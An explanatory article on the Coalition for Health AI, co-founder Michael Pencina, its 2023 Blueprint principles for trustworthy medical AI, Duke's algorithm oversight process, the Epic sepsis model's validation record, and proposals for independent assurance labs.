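# Michael Pencina, the Coalition for Health AI and its 2023 Blueprint

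## How the coalition began and what Pencina contributed

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US group of health systems, companies and other bodies that writes voluntary guidance for medical AI. A health system is an organisation that runs hospitals and clinics, such as Duke Health or Mayo Clinic. CHAI began as an informal alliance and became a nonprofit in March 2024. Its best-known early publication is the 24-page *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023; "the Blueprint"). The Blueprint describes what makes a medical AI tool trustworthy and proposes independent laboratories to test them.

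Michael Pencina, then a biostatistician at Duke University in North Carolina, was one of the coalition's founders. He earned master's degrees at the University of Warsaw and a doctorate in mathematics and statistics at Boston University, worked on the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease, and moved to Duke in 2013. These details come from the biography that Duke's library posts beside a paper he co-wrote, Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of … prediction models*. Much of his research is about how to tell whether a predictive algorithm works. He was already the medical school's vice dean for data science when he became director of the university's health AI programme in October 2021, according to Duke AI Health's *Vice Dean for Data Science Michael Pencina … takes the role of Director*.

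### Why hospitals wanted common rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, reviews some medical software as a device, but a great deal of software never goes through that review. Since 2016, US law has exempted certain programs that advise clinicians if the clinician can check the reasoning behind the advice. According to *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, even explainable algorithms of moderate to high risk would probably stay unregulated under non-binding recommendations the FDA issued in 2019. Nobody outside the company selling such a tool would have to confirm its accuracy or look for unintended harm once clinicians were using it. The FDA issued final guidance in 2022, after CHAI had begun holding meetings.

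In *Building Better Guardrails for Algorithmic Medicine*, an article for Duke AI Health, McCall quotes Pencina on a "Wild West" period when hospitals built or bought algorithms and ran them on their own data, sometimes with little oversight. McCall gives the example of a tool that was supposed to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it raised false alarms and missed patients who had sepsis. Such failures often come from dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a tool and the data it is later run on, which a hospital cannot detect from a vendor's marketing material.

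The Blueprint lists more than a dozen guides that were already available to anyone who wanted to do better. Model cards, which are short standard summaries of a tool's purpose, data, performance and limits, apply to machine learning in general. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are for clinical trials, while TRIPOD and PROBAST are for published studies of prediction models. CHAI complained that few of these guides helped a health system assess a clinical tool as a whole, and McCall lists harmonising competing recommendations among the coalition's chief tasks.

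### Duke's own review process

Duke built Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight before CHAI existed. It is Duke's internal process for reviewing algorithms before and after clinicians use them on patients. Bedoya and colleagues reported that they had been adding models to its portfolio since January 2021 and that it included 52 when they wrote.

Teams must first register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke Health, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. This includes machine learning, formulas based on clinicians' consensus, and tools that put published clinical guidelines into software.

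The algorithm then goes through four phases defined in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026). During model development, the team measures the algorithm's performance on past patient records and validates it on internal and external data. In silent evaluation, the algorithm runs on live data from a clinic but clinicians don't see its alerts, so the team can compare its predictions with what happens to patients without affecting their care. Faults like those of the sepsis tool should show up in this phase. In effectiveness evaluation, a small group of users tries the tool, and the team compares its performance and uptake with the existing standard. General deployment extends the tool to ordinary clinical work on a larger scale, with regular checks for drift in performance.

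Checkpoints divide the phases, and the team has to satisfy reviewers before it goes on. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review of such schemes, calls these checkpoints "regulatory stop points". Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence for reviewers that includes a training plan, screenshots of the interface, and a fact sheet that users can find. The team must also document any change to the model's inputs, its recommended thresholds or the decisions it supports, because such a change can alter the tool's regulatory status. Reviewers may ask for a research protocol with ethics-board approval before the tool is used in clinical care.

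The decision rests with a committee that Pencina chaired jointly with Eric Poon, the physician who runs Duke's health information systems. Three subcommittees fed into it, covering regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists a university lawyer, the executive director of the research ethics board and the health system's chief nursing information officer among the members, so statisticians did not judge algorithms alone. Armando Bedoya, the paper's lead author, told Duke AI Health in *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* that the committee follows a model from development through the entire time it is in use.

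The count of 52 models measures reach, not whether patients fared better. Still, Duke's later phases required testing in real clinical settings, which the research literature rarely supplied. Gadhoumi and colleagues, most of them at Duke, reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in healthcare algorithms and found that none had tried its method in such a setting, so all of that work belonged to the first of Duke's four phases.

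On a 2024 podcast of the NIH Collaboratory, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, Pencina called ABCDS Oversight "a big impetus" for starting CHAI. He said Duke had a way to govern algorithms and wanted to share it, and like-minded partners joined. ABCDS Oversight followed the FDA's evaluation of medical devices, he said. In the early days he joked that he and his colleagues were "playing mini FDA" inside their own health system.

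This is one founder's recollection of his own project, which Pencina qualified with "from my perspective". On the same podcast, Brian Anderson, a physician and fellow founder, instead began the story at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. He worked there at the time, and he said "we" founded and launched the partnership there. The two accounts are compatible, since a coalition can have more than one origin. The dates also give some support to Pencina's claim, because ABCDS Oversight was managing models by January 2021, before CHAI's first public steps.

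### Eight founders and more than one founding date

Anderson recalled on the podcast that CHAI "started with eight of us", including him and Pencina. Two CHAI announcements identify six of the eight. *Coalition for Health AI Unveils Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2023), CHAI's press release for the Blueprint, lists four co-founders: Anderson of MITRE, Pencina of Duke, John Halamka, who was president of Mayo Clinic Platform, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. When CHAI (2024) presented its first board of directors, it also described as co-founders Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, and Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had also founded a medical AI company.

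The early list of members, in an update from CHAI (2023), has ten organisations: the six founders' institutions plus Google, Change Healthcare, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of California, San Francisco. The missing pair may have come from among those four, but the list is only a hint because CHAI used the word "founding" loosely. The April 2023 press release included the software company SAS among the "founding members", although SAS was not on the earlier list.

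Accounts of the founding date also differ. Some give 2021 or December 2021, while others give March 2022 or spring 2022. CHAI's own early statements give spring 2022. The most likely explanation is that people are dating different events, because the original CHAI was informal. Anderson described it as a "coalition of the willing" that was "not a formal entity". The 2021 dates would fit the first conversations among the eight, and the 2022 dates would fit the public launch, after which the workshops began. The legal organisation, a nonprofit, followed in 2024.

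### From workshops to version 1.0

CHAI held meetings through most of 2022. The first, a two-day meeting on bias, equity and fairness, produced a 15-page topic paper that CHAI published for public comment. The paper covered designing for health equity from the start, measuring fairness, and reducing bias against marginalised groups in data, models and their application. Virtual workshops followed, first on testability, usability and safety, then on transparency, and on reliability and monitoring. Each had its own paper. This account comes from CHAI's update, on a page dated 1 October 2023. The date must be a year late, because CHAI describes its launch there as "this spring" and promises to finish its framework in mid-October.

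The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, set up by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and his wife, provided funding. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, academics and civil society groups together to work on AI practice, collaborated on the meetings. The sources differ on which meeting the foundation paid for. CHAI's update says it funded the first, while McCall says it funded a hybrid meeting, held online and in person, that closed the series. Both may be right, since CHAI thanks the foundation in the Blueprint's acknowledgements for funding a series of virtual meetings and convenings.

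In October 2022 CHAI posted a first draft of the Blueprint for public comment. It had meant to share its recommendations by the end of that year, but version 1.0 appeared on 4 April 2023, with a public webinar the next day. CHAI said the draft had informed the final text, but did not say in its press release how many people had commented or what changed as a result. By then the coalition had grown to more than 150 organisations. At the release, Pencina praised the collaboration and the decision to treat the Blueprint as a "living document" that CHAI could revise as understanding of medical AI changed.

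### How much of the Blueprint is Pencina's

The Blueprint names no individual authors. CHAI presents it as a summary of discussions among experts and thanks a steering committee whose institutions include Duke Health, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Google and Microsoft. The document carries separate copyright notices for the MITRE Corporation and Duke University. Employers usually own what their staff write, so the notices suggest that unnamed people at MITRE and Duke did much of the drafting.

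Duke had at least one other strong candidate. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, the founding director of ABCDS Oversight and second author of the 2022 paper, was "co-leading CHAI's efforts" in the autumn of that year, in McCall's words. In 2024 CHAI issued the detailed manual that the Blueprint had called for, *Assurance Standards Guide* (Economou, Elmore and colleagues, 2024), and this time it credited a principal writing team. The team's five members include McCall and Economou-Zavlanos, who is listed as Economou, but not Pencina. This does not settle who wrote the 2023 Blueprint, but it does show that the founders could leave the writing to others.

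There is better evidence that Pencina influenced the Blueprint than that he wrote it. The Blueprint lists ABCDS Oversight among the existing resources for judging whether a model is fit for clinical use, and it cites work by Pencina, Shah, Saria and Halamka. Its emphasis on testing a tool throughout its life, from conception through deployment, also resembles Duke's practice. But the citations show only that the drafters had read this work, and by 2022 many others besides Duke were considering the whole life of an algorithm. The structure of the principles came from outside Duke, since CHAI arranged them to parallel definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Pencina can confidently claim that he helped found the coalition and brought it a working example that he had helped build.

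He also spoke publicly for the coalition, especially on equity. After the first workshop, he welcomed the group's "strong commitment to making equity the cornerstone" of its ethical framework. He said that AI could improve care for everyone but that nobody should take this for granted, and that patients and physicians needed to contribute alongside programmers and manufacturers. McCall repeats part of this statement and calls him "co-chair" in the same sentence. That may refer to the ABCDS committee, since no other account gives Pencina such a title at CHAI in 2022.

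### Pencina after the Blueprint

In March 2024 CHAI, now a nonprofit, announced a board with Halamka as chair and Pencina as secretary and treasurer, his first formal office in the coalition. It also appointed Anderson chief executive. More than 1,300 organisations had joined by then. On the podcast a few months later, Anderson put the figure above 2,500, and Pencina said his hope for CHAI was "bringing order to chaos". Health systems kept asking him which of the many available AI tools to use, and for what. He wanted a searchable registry of AI tools where a hospital could read how others had fared with each one.

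In September 2025 Pencina returned to the question of what happens to a tool once it is on sale, co-writing *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) for the Paragon Health Institute. He left his Duke leadership posts on September 30 to become chief AI scientist at UnitedHealth Group, according to Duke AI Health's *Leadership Update*. UnitedHealth is the largest US health insurer, and its Optum business was on the steering committee that CHAI thanked in the Blueprint. Duke's library page now lists him as an adjunct professor. The university's notice of his departure calls him a co-founder of CHAI but does not mention his board seat, and it is unclear whether he still holds it.

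ABCDS Oversight carried on without him. Economou-Zavlanos directs the wider programme that houses it, and Duke Health still describes it as the programme's flagship.

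## The Blueprint's principles and what each asks of an AI tool

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of models for detecting the disease or predicting which patients would become severely ill. CHAI's Blueprint cited two reviews of these models as evidence that medical AI urgently needed common rules. By its account, the first review assessed 415 models that read chest X-rays and CT scans and found that none met its intended purpose. The second found a "high or unclear" risk of bias in all 232 models it assessed.

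CHAI's summary of the first review is slightly wrong. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) identified 2,212 studies and kept 415 after an initial screening, so the figure is a count of papers rather than models. Only the 61 that passed a quality check went into the review. But the paper was as harsh as CHAI's summary, concluding that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

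The second review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), was a "living" one, updated as new models appeared. An early version covered 66 models, and the total later reached 784. CHAI did not explain that "bias" here is a technical term for weaknesses in a study's design or analysis that could make a model seem better than it is. A high risk of bias is therefore a reason to distrust a model's published accuracy, but it does not prove that the model fails, and it has nothing to do with race or sex. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* supports CHAI on the narrower point of risk of bias, reporting that every mortality model in the review's July 2020 update had a high risk in at least one respect.

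Many of the models were also hard for outsiders to check. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* started with 144 models from the living review and could test only four on patients in low- and middle-income countries. For most of the others, the available records lacked the data the models needed. Eleven could not be tested because their developers had not published the full model and did not supply it on request.

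### Seven principles, six of them close to NIST's

CHAI followed the definitions of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* of its AI Risk Management Framework (2023). NIST is now revising the framework. The table summarizes CHAI's definitions and their main differences from NIST's.

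| Principle | What CHAI asks of a tool | Difference from NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | It is valid, reliable, testable and usable, and brings a specific benefit to patients or the delivery of care | NIST has only "valid and reliable" |
| Safe | Its use does not lead to worse outcomes for patients, providers or the health system | NIST refers to danger to life, health, property or the environment, without comparing the tool with existing care |
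| Accountable and transparent | The people responsible for it allow audits, minimise harm and report it; people who use it, or whose data it processes, can get information about it | NIST mentions only people who interact with the system |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand its mechanism and the meaning of its output | None in the definitions |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It does not, by action or inaction, raise any group's risk of bias or unfair outcomes | CHAI adds a goal of health equity and types of bias found in medical data |
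| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users, withstands unexpected events and, if it must fail, fails safely | CHAI stresses that health software has to stay available |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, and meets the legal rules for health data | CHAI adds specific health privacy laws |

The Blueprint's main change from NIST's framework is its first principle, that a tool be useful. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. CHAI kept both but made them part of usefulness, so an accurate tool fails the first principle if clinicians cannot use it or if it does not benefit patients.

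Reliability means that a tool performs its function without failure for a set time under stated conditions. CHAI adds that results should be consistent between hospitals and between units of the same hospital. Testability is the extent to which someone can verify that a tool meets all the other standards, and CHAI wants this testing to continue for as long as the tool is in use. Usability is the quality of the user's experience. Except in emergencies, CHAI prefers alerts that do not interrupt clinicians, because constant interruptions cause "alert fatigue".

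A health system should weigh all seven principles when it decides whether to deploy or withdraw a tool, and should revisit that decision periodically.

### Valid but not beneficial: Epic's sepsis model

Validity is evidence that a tool meets the requirements of its intended use, while benefit is the good it does for health minus the harm. CHAI's description of validity includes "intended purpose and benefit," which blurs the two, but the history of one widely used tool shows why they need separate tests.

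Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records software used in many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis. This is the sepsis tool in McCall's example. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 27,697 of their hospital's patients, who had 38,455 stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

The team measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a patient who develops a condition above one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than the company's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It also raised alerts in 6,971 hospital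 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

Epic replied that the model would have caught 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the warnings could have helped them. But the hospital would have had to deal with alerts in about 38 stays for each such patient. One of the study's researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and he considered Epic's reliance on billing codes imprecise. A claim that a tool is valid therefore depends on how the tester defines the outcome.

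It also depends on which part of a patient's stay the tester examines. Another Michigan team took the model's scores for 77,000 adults in hospital and calculated how often it ranked patients with sepsis above those without. Over the whole stay, the figure was 87%, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model's scores reflected doctors' own suspicions, which showed in the tests and treatments they had ordered, so the model could score well without giving doctors any new information.

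The Epic sepsis model also performed inconsistently across hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, before the final Blueprint appeared, so CHAI's text cannot have prompted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

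This is a clear gain in validity, but the evidence of benefit is weaker. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. They did not set out to measure whether the model reduced deaths. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

Even the new version's AUC depends on which scores researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 when counting each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when counting every score the model produced. The second figure better reflects how the model performs for a nurse who sees the scores change throughout a shift.

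### Transparent, explainable and interpretable

NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which readers easily confuse. Transparency lets people see what happened in a system. Explainability lets them see how the system reached a decision, and interpretability lets them understand why it did so and what the result means for the user.

For Epic's first model, transparency would include telling hospitals that antibiotic orders were among its inputs. An explanation would describe how the model, a form of logistic regression, weights its inputs and combines them into a score. An interpretation would help a doctor understand why a particular patient scored 6. Transparency alone might have exposed the model's main weakness, because a hospital that knew about the antibiotic orders could have suspected that the model was reacting to treatment.

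CHAI wanted developers to disclose a model's intended use, design decisions, training data, performance, and level of confidence in each output. It acknowledged that some algorithms and data are proprietary and left that problem for later guidance.

According to CHAI, when a tool is explainable but not interpretable, doctors understand how the model works in general but may be unable to find the fault in a result for a particular patient. If the tool is interpretable but not explainable, they can understand that result but may not know what to expect from the model with the next patient. CHAI also noted that more explanation can make a tool harder to use.

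### Safety and fairness as comparisons with existing care

CHAI's minimum standard for safety is that a tool should not create worse outcomes than the status quo. This test is practical for a hospital because existing care also harms some patients. But the hospital must know its outcomes from before it adopted the tool, and CHAI conceded that the status quo can be difficult to define. The test must also cover how people behave when they use the tool. CHAI warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion uncritically, which can lead to the wrong treatment when the tool occasionally gives a wrong output.

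CHAI used a similar comparison for fairness. It said AI should not increase any group's risk of unfair outcomes, much as a non-inferiority study tests whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one. The analogy is incomplete because researchers running a non-inferiority trial decide beforehand how much worse a result they will tolerate, and CHAI proposed no such margin.

The comparison is also hard to reconcile with CHAI's definition of bias, which includes differences between groups that AI perpetuates as well as those it worsens. A tool that exactly reproduced an existing racial gap would be biased under that definition but could pass a test that requires it to be no worse than before.

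CHAI followed NIST in dividing bias into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society as well as from data. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. CHAI gives the example of a patient from American Samoa. A training set may contain too few similar people to show whether the model works for that patient. Human-cognitive bias arises in how people read a system's output or fill in missing information.

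CHAI listed several types of systemic bias that matter in medicine. Measurement bias occurs when the quality of the data, or the way it is calculated, differs between groups. Missing validation bias occurs when nobody checks a tool's performance in subgroups before deployment. Modelling bias occurs when a model's design produces inequitable results. Label bias occurs when developers train a model to predict an outcome, called the "label", that is a biased substitute for the one they care about.

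### Label bias: cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias involves a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra help automatically. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). If equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

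The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would have found little wrong.

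To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. Doctors had the final say on enrolment for many patients, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each level of risk.

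The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In an experiment, the researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The paper describes wider use of the improvement only as a goal.

CHAI cited neither this study nor the 2021 sepsis study in the Blueprint, although hospitals were already using the tools they examined on patients. The two cases would have supported the principles better than reviews of published COVID-19 models. CHAI warned that proxies can make a model unsafe or unfair, and it cited a playbook on algorithmic bias from the University of Chicago's business school, where one of the cost study's authors worked.

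### What the text leaves open

The Blueprint sets no numerical thresholds for how many sepsis cases a model may miss or how large a gap between racial groups is acceptable. Health systems have good reason to use different alert settings. In the 2026 study of Epic's second version, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. They could still be held to the same minimum level of performance, which each site could reach with its own setting.

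CHAI also gave no rule for conflicts between principles. It asked organisations to weigh the trade-offs explicitly but left the choice to them. NIST also avoids ranking its characteristics, but it says organisations should make the choice transparently and be able to justify it.

The Blueprint gives security and privacy one paragraph each. NIST names threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and the theft of models, but the Blueprint names neither. Its privacy paragraph mostly refers to existing laws, including the US health privacy act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the European Union's data protection regulation.

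The Blueprint does not mention generative AI or language models, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before its publication. CHAI's first draft predated that release, which may explain the omission.

CHAI described the Blueprint as a step towards a standard, so these gaps are less serious than they would be in a finished one. In discussing usefulness, safety and transparency, CHAI repeatedly left questions for a future assurance standards guide, such as who should measure usability and how hospitals should report safety events. The Blueprint is more useful as an agenda for that guide than as a test a hospital could apply. But the agenda is uneven, because CHAI left no such questions on explainability, fairness, security or privacy.

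### From principles to yes-or-no questions

Five workgroups began meeting weekly in April 2023 to write the guide, each with a share of the principles. CHAI released a draft for public comment on 26 June 2024, as Sohail (2024) reported in *CHAI Releases Draft Responsible Health AI Framework*. In it, Economou and colleagues reduced the seven principles to five themes:

- usefulness, usability and efficacy
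- fairness and equity
- safety and reliability
- transparency, intelligibility and accountability
- security and privacy

Reliability thus moved from usefulness to safety, and explainability lost its separate heading.

The larger change was that the guide applies all five themes at each of six stages, from defining the problem to deploying and monitoring the tool. It works through six examples, including mammography and a generative AI tool that finds information in patient records. It also has an appendix on privacy and cybersecurity, so within 15 months CHAI had addressed two of the areas the Blueprint covered least. The guide does not cover AI products sold directly to consumers.

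A companion checklist turns the guidance into yes-or-no questions. CHAI (2025) intended it first for developers and health systems to review their own work, and then as a record for an independent reviewer to examine. The checklist is much easier to apply than the Blueprint's prose. But a yes may show only that a team followed a recommended practice, such as measuring performance in different groups, not that the results were good enough.

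CHAI also formed a work group on generative AI to find criteria and metrics for tools that summarise clinical notes. The Blueprint had recommended model cards for transparency, comparing them to nutrition labels. CHAI later developed its own version, the Applied Model Card, and has since moved the details and examples to its online registry, according to a notice on its website.

By March 2025 the draft had become CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2025). The opening chapters changed more in vocabulary than in substance. "Fairness and equity" became "fairness", "inequitable outcomes" became "unbalanced outcomes", and "assurance standards" became "responsible AI guidance". A passage on medicine's history of racial, gender and economic inequity stayed. The new wording appeared two months after the second Trump administration took office. Because the administration opposed diversity and equity programmes,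 the timing suggests a political motive but does not prove one.

In an editorial note that appears in both versions, CHAI promises to identify more clearly in future editions who is responsible for each action at each stage of a tool's life.

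## The proposal for independent testing and what became of it

CHAI designed its checklist to leave a record that independent reviewers could examine, but no such reviewers existed. The last part of the Blueprint had proposed creating them in the form of assurance labs, which would use shared standards to test AI tools and assess health systems' readiness to use them.

### What the Blueprint proposed

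Developers and vendors would submit their tools to a lab, and health systems would submit their processes for choosing and overseeing algorithms. The lab would run a tool on patient data in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, and look for bias, falling accuracy as the data changed, and evidence that the tool was useful. CHAI wanted every report to have the same format, perhaps that of a model card. Privacy-preserving software might allow testing without hospitals handing over their data or developers their code. CHAI accepted that some performance figures might go only to certain users, especially at first. That would have made the labs more attractive to vendors, but it could have kept poor results from the hospitals that most needed to see them.

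Health systems would have to reach a minimum level of competence. For example, each should have someone responsible for making sure that a predictive model does not harm some groups more than others. Large medical centres might already have the staff for this, but small and rural ones might not. CHAI therefore proposed an advisory service alongside the labs, so that patients' access to trustworthy AI would not depend on where they lived.

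The labs also needed a common definition of value, standard contracts and registries. Many health systems lose money, and their leaders want to know what benefit a tool will bring before they take on more paperwork. An evaluator could estimate this by simulating several days of clinical work. A tool that raises forty alerts a day is worth much less than it seems if staff have time to handle only ten. Standard tick-box contracts would save hospitals and developers from negotiating each test separately. Registries would list AI tools much as the US government's public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, lists clinical trials. Patients could look up the tools in use at their hospital, and clinicians could check whether a tool was likely to work for a particular patient.

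CHAI also required a lab to be independent. A lab without conflicts of interest could apply minimum requirements instead of picking winners. CHAI did not say who would pay for the tests.

### The 2023 JAMA article

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), which the medical journal JAMA put online in December 2023, developed the idea. Five of its nine authors (Shah, Halamka, Saria, Pencina and Anderson) were founders of CHAI. Two were federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT. The other two were Callahan and Hildahl.

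They proposed a public-private network of labs that could test a tool in varying depth. A lab might measure only accuracy and bias for one use, or it might also compare results between groups of patients, watch clinicians use the tool, or simulate the effects of its output under a hospital's own policies and staffing. The labs would monitor tools after deployment, help put regulators' guidance into practice, and supply a public national registry. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the authors wanted the same rigour for unregulated tools, including those for billing and scheduling.

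They also suggested that labs could help developers fix faults such as bias. This conflicts with the labs' independence, because a lab that had helped fix a model would then be judging its own work.

The article considered other structures: local labs, government labs, commercial labs, and support for developers to test their tools locally. Halamka and Cerrato (2024) wrote in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* that small hospitals would fall behind if every provider had to run its own lab, and that commercial labs run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. Shah and colleagues recommended starting with a few labs trying different approaches. Within months, Anderson was expecting about 30 labs that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

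### Need and common criteria

The case for such a network depends on five claims: many hospitals cannot test tools on their own, experts can agree on common criteria, a central test predicts how a tool will perform locally, the tester can be independent, and someone will pay to have tools tested before they are bought.

The claim about hospitals is the easiest to defend. Anderson later said that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models, and a rural clinic has no such budget. The objection is that even with a report issued before purchase, a hospital must still monitor the tool for as long as clinicians use it. In October 2024 Anderson admitted that CHAI had not worked out how poorer health systems would manage this, and said the problem "deeply concerns me" (Fierce Healthcare, *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance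 labs*).

CHAI made some progress on common criteria. It worked with the ANSI National Accreditation Board to draft rules for certifying assurance labs that met ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. But that standard covers a lab's competence and doesn't specify how well a medical tool must perform. The tools also vary widely, and one participant at a CHAI meeting compared the range to a microwave, a boat and an airplane.

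There is still no agreement on pass marks. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said that nobody knew. This is a stronger objection to certifying tools than to testing them, because if all labs measured in the same way, they could publish comparable results and let hospitals decide. If they measured differently, developers could choose whichever lab gave them the best result, as Anderson foresaw.

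### Whether a central test predicts local performance

Suppose a lab finds that a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alert for 80% of patients who have a condition and raises none for 90% of those who do not. Two hospitals then each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Condition affects 10% of patients | Condition affects 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
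| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, but staff at the second would answer about six false alarms for every real case, compared with about one at the first. A lab could solve this part of the problem by publishing those two measures and letting each hospital factor in its own rate of disease.

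Sensitivity and specificity can change too, which is a harder problem. Pencina and Shah made this case a month after the Blueprint appeared, in *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), written with three Oxford researchers and a Stanford bioengineer who also worked at Oxford. They criticised the usual reliance on external validation, which means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it. They argued that such a test supports claims only about one population, at one facility, during one period. They cited a study across 179 US facilities in which differences in the data between facilities significantly affected how well a model predicted deaths.

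They were most doubtful about models that use "operational inputs", meaning data about how a hospital delivers care, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model. They wrote that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

They proposed recurring local validation instead. A hospital first tests a tool on its own past records. It then runs the tool in "silent mode", as in Duke's silent evaluation, and uses the results to adjust the model. After deployment it repeats the checks regularly, since patients and practices change. The approach comes from the software industry, where engineers continually monitor and update models in use.

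The evidence in the paper shows that one external test is not enough, but it gives less support to the further suggestion that such tests may be unnecessary. An outside test can still expose a bad model before anyone relies on it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* gives the example of the Framingham risk score for heart disease. Researchers tested the score on British data and found that its predictions were systematically off and that it brought no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. A central lab could therefore reject tools with more confidence than it could approve them for every hospital.

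Seven months after the validation paper, Pencina and Shah co-authored the JAMA proposal for a national network. The two positions are compatible if labs test first and hospitals keep testing afterwards, which is how Pencina reconciled them on the NIH Collaboratory podcast in 2024. He said that medicine "absolutely" needed recurring local validation, but that users could not carry the burden alone. He compared an algorithm to a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. A manufacturer does not give a hospital a stent and tell it to find out whether the device is safe. In his view, developers should do their share of the testing, and hospitals should monitor the results and share what they learn with the developers.

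The stent is a good comparison for who should bear the burden, but a weaker one for what a central test can prove, because whether a stent works does not depend on how a hospital keeps its records. On the same podcast, Anderson made the more practical argument that with local testing alone, a hospital would have to buy a tool and pay to configure it before learning whether it worked.

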